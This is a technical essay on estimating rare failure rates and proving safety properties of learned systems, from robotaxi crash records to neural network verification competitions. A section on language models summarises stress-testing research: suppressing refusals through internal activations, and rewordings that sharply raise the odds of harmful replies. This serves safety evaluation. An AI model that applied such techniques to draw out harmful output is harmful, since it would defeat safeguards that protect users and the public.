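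This record is much weaker evidence about deaths. At the national rate for 2013, human drivers would have about 2.9 deaths in 270 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed to show parity. With one death, the upper limit on the death rate would be 1.8 per 100 million miles, and with two it would be 2.3, more than twice the human rate. The national rate is a rough benchmark for robotaxis because it includes motorcycles and rural roads. Deaths may not have fallen by the same 82%, because fatal crashes are a small and unusual fraction of all injury crashes.

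On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. According to Fortune, several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. A week later, its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026) that the company had also issued two safety recalls by the end of the month, one of which had no fix yet.

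These events are compatible with the 82% figure. If nobody was hurt, the closure added nothing to the count of injury crashes. Even if such errors sometimes cause injuries, they will barely affect the average as long as closures of this kind are rare. If the fleet met one every ten million miles, it would have met 27 in the whole record. It could have mishandled all 27, injured someone in three of them, and still had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

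That several cars entered the same closure also matters. Human drivers differ, so one person's mistake is weak evidence of what the next will do. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same place, so a fleet can fail many times before anyone intervenes. Miles from a thousand such cars help estimate the average, but the cars' decisions in an unfamiliar situation are not independent.

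## Searching for rare failures in simulation

A simulator can put a system through millions of situations without risking a car or an aircraft, and testers can choose which situations to run. They do this to find failures and to estimate how often failures occur, but achieving one does not achieve the other. In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, Ray and Thakkar (2026) give the example of an airliner's terrain-warning system. Automated testing finds a combination of altitude, descent rate and nearby ground for which the warning sounds too late. This establishes that the fault exists, but an authority with a numerical safety limit still needs to know how often the fleet meets those conditions. Similarly, 40 crashes in 100 simulated runs do not mean a 40% failure rate if the testers steered the runs towards crashes.

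The simplest way to estimate a rate is to draw situations at random, with the probabilities they have in use, and count the failures. If the failure probability is $p$ and there are $N$ runs, the typical error of the estimate, as a fraction of $p$, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}.$$

Estimating a failure probability with an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. For a one-in-a-million event, that means about 100 million runs. At one second per run, this would take a single processor three years, or a thousand processors 28 hours. For a one-in-a-billion event, the thousand processors would take three years.

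### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of a situation $x$ in use, and $q(x)$ its probability in an altered distribution that the testers choose. Let $F(x)$ be 1 if the system fails in that situation and 0 if it does not. Then

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[F(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}F(x)\right] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}F(x_i),$$

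where the $N$ situations $x_i$ come from $q$. This is the same density-ratio weighting that relates error in training to error in use.

Suppose the car in front brakes hard in one encounter in 10,000, and the system under test then crashes 1% of the time. If it never crashes otherwise, its failure probability is one in a million. If testers make the car in front brake hard in half of the simulated encounters, about one run in 200 ends in a crash, and each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. Getting the 100 crashes needed for a 10% error then takes about 20,000 runs instead of 100 million.

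The formula is valid only if every failure that can happen under $p$ can also happen under $q$. Suppose that the system also hits every pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van, and that one encounter in 100,000 involves such a pedestrian. The true failure probability is then 11 in a million. If $q$ includes no such pedestrians, the estimate still settles at one in a million, and further runs only make it look more precise.

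Including the pedestrians too rarely is about as bad. If they appear in one simulated encounter in ten million, each of these crashes has a weight of 100. A test of 20,000 runs would contain none of them 99.8% of the time, and would then report a crash rate of about one in a million. If it contained one, it would report about one in 200. The average over many tests would be right, but a tester who runs only one will get a rate that is far too low or far too high.

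A common safeguard is to draw half the situations from the original distribution. No weight can then exceed 2, which prevents the wild overestimates. But 20,000 runs would still miss the failure involving pedestrians about nine times in ten, because although that failure can still be sampled, the safeguard doesn't make it any easier to find.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting does not require testers to know beforehand which situations are dangerous. It needs a score $s$ for how close a run came to failure, such as the smallest gap between two cars, with higher scores for smaller gaps. For a series of rising thresholds $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K$, the last of which is failure itself,

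$$\Pr(s \ge L_K) = \Pr(s \ge L_1)\prod_{k=2}^{K}\Pr(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}).$$

Testers start with a few thousand random runs and keep the 10% that came closest to failure. The kept run farthest from failure sets a threshold. The testers copy the kept runs to restore the original number, then vary each copy at random, rejecting any change that would take it farther from failure than the threshold. The variations follow the assumed probabilities of the conditions, so the copies become a fair sample of all runs that meet the threshold. The testers repeat these steps with the new runs until some fail.

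If each of six stages has a probability of 0.1, the failure probability is $0.1^6$, or one in a million. With $n$ independent runs at each stage, the squared relative error is about $0.9/(0.1\,n) = 9/n$ per stage, and $54/n$ in total. For a relative error of 10%, the total must equal 0.01, so $n$ must be 5,400, which makes 32,400 runs in all. In practice, more runs are needed because copies of the same run resemble one another.

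The method depends on the score. If a crash can happen without a near miss first, for example because the software freezes on an open road, small variations of near misses are unlikely to produce it, so the estimate will usually leave it out, as importance sampling left out the pedestrians.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

Testers who only want to find failures do not need a fair sample of runs. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure. A simulated encounter unfolds in steps, and at each step $t$ chance supplies a disturbance $x_t$, such as a sensor error or a pilot's slow response. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the task is

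$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad\text{subject to the run ending in failure},$$

where $s_t$ is now the situation at step $t$. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices bring the highest total reward, suits this kind of sum. The program chooses the disturbances. Improbable ones cost it more, and a run that ends without a failure brings a penalty that grows with the distance of the miss. The program has to control the simulator's random choices, but it does not need to see inside the system under test.

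Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues applied the method to aircraft in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015). They tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Their program used Monte Carlo tree search, which runs most of its simulations on the most promising branches of a tree of choices. It was better than random simulation at finding near collisions and at finding probable ones.

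Knowing the most likely failure helps engineers decide what to fix first, but the failure rate is the total probability of all failures. A single sequence of events with a probability of one in a billion adds less to that rate than 100,000 sequences with a probability of one in 100 billion each, which add up to one in a million. To estimate the rate, engineers can use the failures they find to design the altered distribution for importance sampling.

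### Faster tests for driverless cars

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to estimate how often an autonomous vehicle would crash in ordinary traffic. They modelled that traffic from recordings of human drivers, then trained the simulated cars around the test vehicle to make dangerous manoeuvres at well-chosen moments. They knew how much the training had changed the probability of each manoeuvre, so they could reweight the crashes to correct for it.

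Rarity makes this training difficult too, because nearly every moment of driving is uneventful and carries no information about which manoeuvres cause crashes. He and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the *Nature* study, note that the random error in the learning signal grows exponentially as dangerous events become rarer. The "dense" method removes the uneventful moments from the training data and joins up the critical ones, so the network learns only from those.

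Feng and colleagues reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They also tested a real automated car on a highway track and an urban track, with computer-generated virtual traffic around it. These tests included the real car's steering, braking and delays, but the traffic still came from the model. The method therefore produces the same estimate that the traffic model would eventually give, only sooner. If a car fails mainly when other traffic makes manoeuvres that are rare in the trained model, the estimate can be too low for the same reason as in the pedestrian example.

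### Combining proof with sampling

Ray and Thakkar reduce the number of runs by replacing some of them with proofs. Their tool, DiSE, divides a program's possible inputs into regions according to which branches of the program they follow. An automatic solver then tries to prove that the program gives the same verdict for every input in a region. If it succeeds, the region needs no more testing. Otherwise, DiSE samples inputs from the region.

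In one example, a program always returns "safe" for inputs below 50, which make up 99.43% of use. One call to the solver can confirm this for all of them. For larger inputs, the program's behaviour depends on a condition too complicated for the solver, but the tool can sample directly from those inputs. Random testing of the whole program would reach them only about once in 175 runs.

The saving can be large. If the solver proves everything except a region with probability $w$, the rule of three applies only inside that region. To show that the failure probability is below a limit $\tau$ with 95% confidence, the tool needs about

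$$n = \frac{3w}{\tau}$$

runs without a failure. For a limit of one in a billion, this means three million runs instead of three billion if the unproved region makes up a thousandth of use, and 3,000 if it makes up a millionth. (Ray and Thakkar's guarantee also lets the tool stop whenever the result is precise enough, which adds somewhat to these numbers.)

On 126 benchmark programs, DiSE did better than a version that relied on proof alone, but not consistently better than plain sampling. It computed the exact rate for 59 programs, compared with 51 for the proof-only version, and its median margin of error was 0.3 percentage points, compared with 4.3. Plain sampling had a median margin of only 0.05 points and gave a tighter result than DiSE on 62 programs. Many of these programs had rates close to zero, where plain sampling already gives narrow margins at this level of precision.

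The benchmarks were ordinary programs that work with whole numbers. The tool also takes input probabilities as given, and here they were invented because the benchmark programs have no usage records. Applying the idea to a learned model would require proofs about regions of a neural network's inputs.

### Rare outputs of language models

Language models raise the same problem on a larger scale. If one request in a hundred million leads to a harmful reply, a model that answers ten billion requests will give about a hundred harmful replies. Testers can run the model itself instead of a simulation of it, but they still have to assume a distribution of requests.

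*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests estimation methods against known probabilities. Wu and Hilton fed three small language models random strings of tokens (words or parts of words) and asked how often a model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. They chose tokens for which this probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and measured it with 4.3 billion runs. Each method could use only as much computation as about 65,000 runs, too few for random sampling to find most of these events even once.

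Importance sampling gave the best estimates. The main alternative was less accurate, but it does not need to find an input that produces the token. It records the model's internal activations on many inputs, splits each record into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part as if they were independent. With 65,000 records, this yields more than four billion artificial ones. Wu and Hilton describe a case where searching for an input would be hopeless, in which a model computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

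The ranking of the methods depends partly on how an estimate of zero is scored. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, scored the unadjusted estimates and found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. They also applied multilevel splitting to the models' internal activations. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting beat the recombination method on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates counted more heavily, recombination did better because it tends to overestimate.

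A safety assessor might reasonably prefer the method that errs towards overestimating the probability. But both methods can count internal activations that no real text would produce, and the models tested had at most four layers. The reference values are also imprecise at low probabilities. At one in a billion, 4.3 billion runs contain only about four occurrences, which gives a typical error of 48%.

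A single token is also very different from the harm that worries developers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a model will give a harmful reply to a particular request. Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce many refusals and then a harmful answer. One model with 8 billion parameters gave harmful replies to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.

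To avoid taking so many samples, they alter the model's internal activations so that it refuses less often, sample from the altered model, and reweight the replies. They can also mix in the original model's word probabilities, so that every reply the original could give remains possible. The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison left out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful reply, so it does not test accuracy on much rarer events. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) also samples rare replies, but it uses a random walk over whole texts, and its experiments concern the readability of stories instead of harm.

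Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes of wording can shift the risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4 model, the estimated probability of a harmful reply was about five in a trillion, but it rose to 1.5 in a thousand for the worst of 25 rewordings. Direct sampling could not check the lower figure, but it confirmed that the riskiest rewordings produce harmful replies sooner. An accurate estimate for one phrasing is therefore a poor guide to the risk from another.

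### Forecasting from a small evaluation

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from ordinary requests instead of searching for dangerous ones. It scores each request by $-\log(-\log p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the request produces a chosen harmful output, and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores. Schwarzer and Niekum later trained models to fit this straight-line forecast.

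The main test used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability that any single request in a set of 10,000 to 90,000 would produce the harmful output. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average.

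The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and underestimates are the more dangerous error. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. In most of these tests, "harmful output" meant one fixed sentence, whose probability takes little computation to find. A smaller experiment sampled whole replies and checked them for a telltale keyword. There, the forecasts of whether any request would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases.

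The low forecasts that Schwarzer and Niekum found on toxic messages could have come from a dangerous kind of request missing from the evaluation, or from a curve in what should be a straight line. Such a curve can also make a forecast too high, and chance variation in the highest evaluation scores usually does. In one case, which Schwarzer and Niekum chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast for a small model was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

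Jones and colleagues extrapolated to at most about a thousand times the size of the evaluation, and always drew the larger set of requests from the same source as the smaller one. Angell and colleagues, who combined their own estimates with a similar forecast, reported accurate predictions for "unseen" requests. But they split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, so nearly every unseen request was a rewording of one in the evaluation. Neither experiment shows how well the forecasts would work if users started asking for something new.

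### Checking the simulator and its probabilities

He and colleagues separate the ways in which a simulated failure rate can be wrong. In simplified form, their bound is

$$\text{true rate} \;\le\; \text{simulated rate} + \Delta_{\text{sampling}} + \Delta_{\text{system}} + \Delta_{\text{conditions}}.$$

A failure rate estimated in simulation can be wrong because there were too few runs, because the simulated system differs from the real one (in its sensors or brakes, for example), or because of wrong assumptions about the surroundings, including how often each condition occurs. Importance sampling and splitting reduce only the first of these errors, the sampling error. Proving part of the problem has the same limit, as He and colleagues show in their proposal to combine proof with statistics. If a simulator gives wet roads too much grip, a more precise estimate will still be wrong.

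Engineers can check the system by running the same situation on a test track and in the simulator, then comparing what the car detected and how it moved. Where the results differ, they can correct the simulator and rerun the affected tests. They can check the conditions by comparing simulated traffic with recordings of real traffic. One way is to estimate the density ratio between the two, for instance by training a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier succeeds, its outputs show which situations the simulator produces too often or too rarely.

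These checks work best for common events. Suppose a simulator predicts one episode of hard braking per 1,000 miles and one serious crash per 100 million. In 100,000 miles of real driving, engineers would expect about 100 episodes of hard braking, enough to check that prediction to within about 20%. The chance of seeing no serious crash would be 99.9% if the simulator is right and 99% if the true crash rate is ten times higher, so engineers could not tell which rate is correct.

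Near misses can narrow this gap. He and colleagues describe a method that measures the time between one vehicle leaving a point on the road and another reaching it. Analysts fit a curve to the shortest times and extrapolate to zero, which represents a crash. The method can use real traffic data, but it assumes that crashes are extreme versions of near misses. He and colleagues also warn that the curve's mathematical assumptions may fail in most practical cases.

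Small errors in the assumed probabilities can also multiply. If a failure requires three independent conditions, and the simulator makes each half as common as it really is, the estimated failure rate is eight times too low. Wrongly assuming independence can cause a larger error. The earlier figure of one scene in eight million for snow, netting and a low sun together holds only if the three are independent. If the sun is low in half of all snowy scenes, the combination occurs in one scene in 80,000, a hundred times as often. Engineers who suspect such a link can correct for it using weather records, because the weather does not depend on the system under test.

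He et al. call variables adversarial if they respond strongly to the system's own behaviour, as when people try to defeat its safety measures. Past records of such people are a poor guide, because their behaviour will change with the system. He et al. therefore propose assuming the worst behaviour that is plausible given knowledge of the field, laws and regulations. The resulting failure rate is for an assumed opponent, and a real one may do something the testers ruled out.

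## Proving properties of a trained network

Formal verification proves that a network has a stated property for every input in a stated set, even if the set is infinite, whereas a test on the road or in a simulator checks one input at a time. The proof holds for rare inputs in the set just as it does for common ones.

A verification problem consists of a trained network $f$ with fixed parameters, a set $C$ of inputs, and a property that the outputs must have. Engineers can usually write the property as an inequality, so that the question becomes whether

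$$\min_{x\in C} f(x) > 0.$$

For a classifier, $f(x)$ might be the score for "tank" minus the score for "truck". The set $C$ might contain every image that differs from one photograph of a tank by at most one brightness level in 255 at each pixel. A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, proves the property, finds a counterexample (an input in $C$ that violates it), or stops without an answer, usually because it runs out of time.

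### An example with two neurons

Many networks are built from ReLU neurons. The function $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$ leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Consider a network with one input and two such neurons,

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x),$$

and suppose the task is to prove that $y$ is at most 1.5 whenever $x$ lies between −1 and 1.

The simplest form of bound propagation is interval arithmetic, which calculates the range of each neuron and passes it on to the next layer. Here each of the two neurons ranges from 0 to 1, so interval arithmetic gives their sum a range of 0 to 2. That bound is correct but too loose to settle the question. The true maximum is 1, because the neurons share an input and can't both be positive at once, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent.

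Branch-and-bound deals with this by splitting the problem wherever the bounds are too loose and bounding each part separately. Splitting at $x = 0$ is enough here.

| Input $x$ | $\text{ReLU}(x)$ | $\text{ReLU}(-x)$ | Bounds on $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

The two halves cover every input, and $y$ is at most 1 in both, which proves the property.

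The same method works on larger networks. Once a verifier has fixed whether each ReLU's input is positive or negative, the network is linear on that part of the input set, and exact bounds are easy to find. Given enough time, branch-and-bound can therefore always reach an answer. But each split can double the number of parts, so 300 neurons could produce $2^{300}$ parts, about $2\times10^{90}$. Tighter bounds help because they settle many parts without further splits.

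### How alpha-beta-CROWN tightens the bounds

The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN gets its tighter bounds from straight lines. If a neuron's input $z$ can range from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$, then

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

In the example, the upper lines for the two neurons are $(x+1)/2$ and $(1-x)/2$. They add up to 1, so this method proves that $y$ is at most 1 without splitting. Unlike intervals, the lines bound each neuron as a function of $x$, so the two $x$ terms can cancel.

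The "alpha" in the name is the slope of the lower line. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, but some give tighter bounds than others. With slopes of 1 and 0 for the two neurons, the lower bound on $y$ is $x$, which can be as low as −1. Equal slopes give a lower bound of 0, the true minimum. The verifier improves the slopes by following a gradient, much as training improves a network's parameters.

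The "beta" in *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) is a coefficient that brings the split conditions into the bounds. Suppose the verifier is working on the part where some neuron's input $z$ is at least zero. Earlier bound-propagation methods could treat that neuron as linear, but they could not use the condition $z \ge 0$ to tighten other bounds. *Beta-CROWN* subtracts $\beta z$, with $\beta \ge 0$, from the quantity being bounded from below. Where $z \ge 0$, this cannot raise the quantity, so a lower bound on the result is also a lower bound on the original.

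For instance, the lowest value of $x$ between −1 and 1 is −1. On the half where $x \ge 0$, subtracting $\beta x$ with $\beta = 1$ leaves 0 everywhere, which gives the correct lower bound of 0. With a single input, shrinking the interval would be simpler. But in a deep network, the sign of one neuron can depend on thousands of inputs together, and a restriction on that sign can't be expressed as a simple range for each input.

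General-purpose solvers for linear inequalities can also use these conditions, but they are slow and hard to run on graphics processors (GPUs). Wang and colleagues' method runs on GPUs and was up to a thousand times faster than branch-and-bound with such solvers. The developers have kept extending it, and the competition report by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describes a new step that discards regions already shown to be safe. The developers say this step can cut running time by more than half on one family of control problems.

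### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

Work on ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, contributed much to modern verifiers. ACAS Xu was designed to look up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concern about the memory available in certified aircraft electronics. As a possible replacement, researchers trained 45 small networks that together take up less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right.

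Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of tests could rule out wrong advice between the tested points. Existing verifiers were little help because they could handle only about 10 to 20 hidden neurons. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, to networks with ReLUs. Their program searches for a counterexample. It temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output to mismatch, repairs the mismatches one at a time, and splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases only after five repairs. Splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest.

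The researchers checked ten properties. Two of them require that a network never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. The program proved both properties for 42 networks, taking about eight hours in total for one property and about three and a half hours for the other. Proving a property about distant, slower aircraft took 110 hours for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on another four.

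In one of the failures, the program found an input for which a network contradicted the original table, and the team planned to fix this by retraining. In another, 35 networks violated a property, but the team decided on reflection that their behaviour was acceptable. The experts had not written down exactly what they wanted, even though the networks had just five well-understood inputs.

Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The time a proof takes can grow quickly as it covers larger changes to the input. For one input, their method took six seconds to prove that the advice stays the same under any change of up to 0.01 in the network's scaled inputs. The proof took 22 minutes for changes of up to 0.05 and four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

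The 2026 verification competition used the same networks and properties, with a limit of about two minutes per problem. Three verifiers solved all 186 problems, including those on which Reluplex had run out of time.

### The 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) is the organisers' report on a competition among 13 verifiers, run on rented computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and a timeout scored nothing. The main track had 3,373 problems in 24 groups, and most groups had a total time limit of six hours or less.

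Alpha-beta-CROWN came first, as it had in 2025, and solved 3,164 problems, or 94%. Vibecheck, a newcomer that two researchers built in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, came second with 92%. PyRAT came third with 79%.

A verifier can solve a problem by finding a counterexample, which shows that the network lacks the property, and 1,182 of the winner's answers were counterexamples. Participants voted on which problems to include in the main track, and about a third of those problems concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters, so the 94% is not an estimate of how many practical questions a verifier could answer. The winner's results on five groups of problems show how much the difficulty varies.

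| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Solved by alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | about 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

A network's size alone does not determine how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow changes to only a single pixel, and over such a small set of inputs most neurons have a fixed sign, which leaves few cases to check separately. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, are hard to verify because they multiply quantities that both depend on the input. The two transformers in the competition were simplified for verification and classified only about 60% of ordinary photographs correctly.

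Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This result calls for caution because ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition. The transformer set also excluded cases with easily found counterexamples, so a faulty verifier could go unnoticed.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One network trained to withstand changes of two brightness levels in 255 classified 83.5% of small test photographs correctly, and alpha-beta-CROWN proved the answer robust for 66% of all the photographs. For a network of the same design trained to withstand eight levels, the figures were 57% and 35%. About 5% of 60,000 proof attempts on six networks trained this way were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds. The competition's organisers chose 60 problems, including many of the slow ones, and the winner solved 38.

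### Exact arithmetic and real computers

Most proofs treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, but computers round. In the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0, while $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1. Two programs that run the same network but add its terms in a different order can therefore produce slightly different outputs. For an input very close to a decision boundary, a property may hold in one program and fail in the other.

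Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance. Two contradictory answers could therefore both count as correct if one verifier proved the exact property and another found a violation just outside the permitted inputs. In 2026 the organisers required every counterexample to lie exactly within the permitted inputs, and they computed its output with one fixed program. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, the verifier still received full points, but its answer could not be used to mark another verifier's proof wrong.

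Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results reproducible but doesn't solve the underlying problem, because their reference program also rounds. Some verifiers, including PyRAT when it runs on an ordinary processor, account for rounding in their proofs. Verifiers can also have bugs. Even alpha-beta-CROWN gave one wrong answer on a set of problems designed to catch such faults. A long-term goal of the competition is for verifiers to produce proofs that a separate, simpler program can check. An assurance case would need such a check, or some other reason to trust the verifier.

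### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives up certainty to handle much larger networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a new classifier from an existing one. The new classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the original classifier on each copy, and returns the most common answer. The noise at each pixel value is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$.

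Suppose the most common answer has a probability of at least $p_A$ and every other answer at most $p_B$. The new classifier then gives the same answer for every image within a distance

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is again the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. Distance here is the square root of the sum of squared changes to the pixel values. If the other answers together have probability $1-p_A$, the formula simplifies to $r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. It works because moving the image a distance $d$ also moves the cloud of noisy copies by $d$, which can reduce the probability of the leading answer to no less than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma)$. That stays above one half as long as $d$ is less than $r$.

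With pixel values from 0 to 1, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the radius is $0.5 \times 2.326$, or about 1.16. This is a small distance for an image. Changing one pixel of a colour image from black to white moves the image by $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73, which exceeds the radius. A change of 1.16 spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels alters each value by about three-quarters of a brightness level on a scale of 0 to 255.

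The guarantee is probabilistic because the developer has to estimate $p_A$ by sampling. If all of 1,000 noisy copies produce the same answer, the rule of three gives a $p_A$ of at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, and a radius of 1.37. With 100,000 copies, the radius rises only to about 2.0. More noise would increase the radius but hide detail the classifier needs. The method only requires running the network, so the network's size and design matter much less than in exact verification. But the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, which must run the network many times for every image.

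### What a proof about images leaves out

Most of these proofs about image classifiers concern local robustness, meaning that the classification stays the same under small changes to a chosen image. This is useful against an opponent who can alter pixels slightly, but not against netting over a vehicle, which changes thousands of pixels by large amounts. It also does not show that the original classification was right, since a network that misclassifies a tank as a truck is still locally robust if small changes to the image leave that error in place.

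Developers usually report the share of test images for which they have a proof. This share is an average over the test data, so readers can learn little from it about rare kinds of image.

Some researchers have tried to describe physical changes instead of arbitrary pixel changes. One group of problems in the competition covers camera movements in a room, with the range of images computed from a detailed three-dimensional scan. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 problems, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree. Larger movements change more pixels, which makes both the input set and the bounds much wider.

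A harder problem is stating what the network should recognise. For ACAS Xu, "the other aircraft is directly ahead" can be written as limits on distance and angle, but nobody has a comparable formula for the set of images that show a civilian vehicle. *Science of Safe AI* points out that "semantic" properties like this one typically have no analytical form. Developers can give examples or train a second network to define the category, but even if they proved that the two networks agree, both could still be wrong.

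Even a perfect description of appearance would not be enough to define some categories. A captured vehicle looks the same after it changes sides, so a proof that starts from pixels cannot establish which side it belongs to.

### Proofs that include the camera

A proof about a network also does not cover the machine that uses it. The ACAS Xu proofs concern the network's advice, and Katz and colleagues left it to later work to show that following the advice avoids collisions. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) likewise distinguishes methods that analyse a network in isolation from methods that analyse the whole loop, in which the network's output moves the vehicle and so changes its next input.

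A proof can cover the control loop without modelling images. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) treats perception errors as an outside disturbance and checks whether the vehicle stays safe under the worst errors within an assumed limit. Its examples are a taxiing aircraft and a rover. If the limit comes from testing a camera system, the proof is only as reliable as those tests.

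The alternative is to replace the camera with a small image generator that a verifier can analyse. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a generator that produces exactly one image for each vehicle position. This keeps the proof manageable but leaves out changes in light or weather. A wide range of positions still produces a wide range of images, so the bounds on what the controller will do are loose.

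*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) adds that variation. Its main example is a car that must brake before it hits a stationary obstacle. Twenty times a second, one network uses a camera image to estimate the distance to the obstacle, and another sets the brakes. The image generator takes the car's distance from the obstacle and a few numbers for physical conditions such as lighting. The proof must hold for every combination of these numbers within stated ranges, at every step.

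They divided the starting states, with distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, into 10,000 cells. For each cell, they first ran simulations to look for a crash. If they found none, they tried to prove that the car stops in time by bounding where it can go at each step and by working backwards from a crash to find which states could lead to one.

| Image generator | Proved safe | Crash found | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
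|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, from earlier work | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, new | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

This is a large advance on the earlier method, which left 3,868 of the greyscale cells unresolved. Full braking in this model slows the car by 7.9 metres per second squared, so a car at 30 metres per second needs about 57 metres to stop. By that calculation, about 32% of the starting states leave too little room to stop even with perfect perception. These states account for most of the crash cells, so the crashes are less alarming than their number suggests.

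Almost all the unresolved colour cells were still waiting for analysis, and Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total, even though the images are only 32 pixels on a side. To get the colour result, they also had to replace the original distance estimator, which uses the same "attention" mechanism as transformers, with a simpler one whose average error was more than twice as large. In a comparison limited to about 10 GPU-hours, the procedure proved 120 cells safe with the simpler estimator and 10 with one of the original size. A designer may have to choose between the more accurate component and the one that is easier to prove safe.

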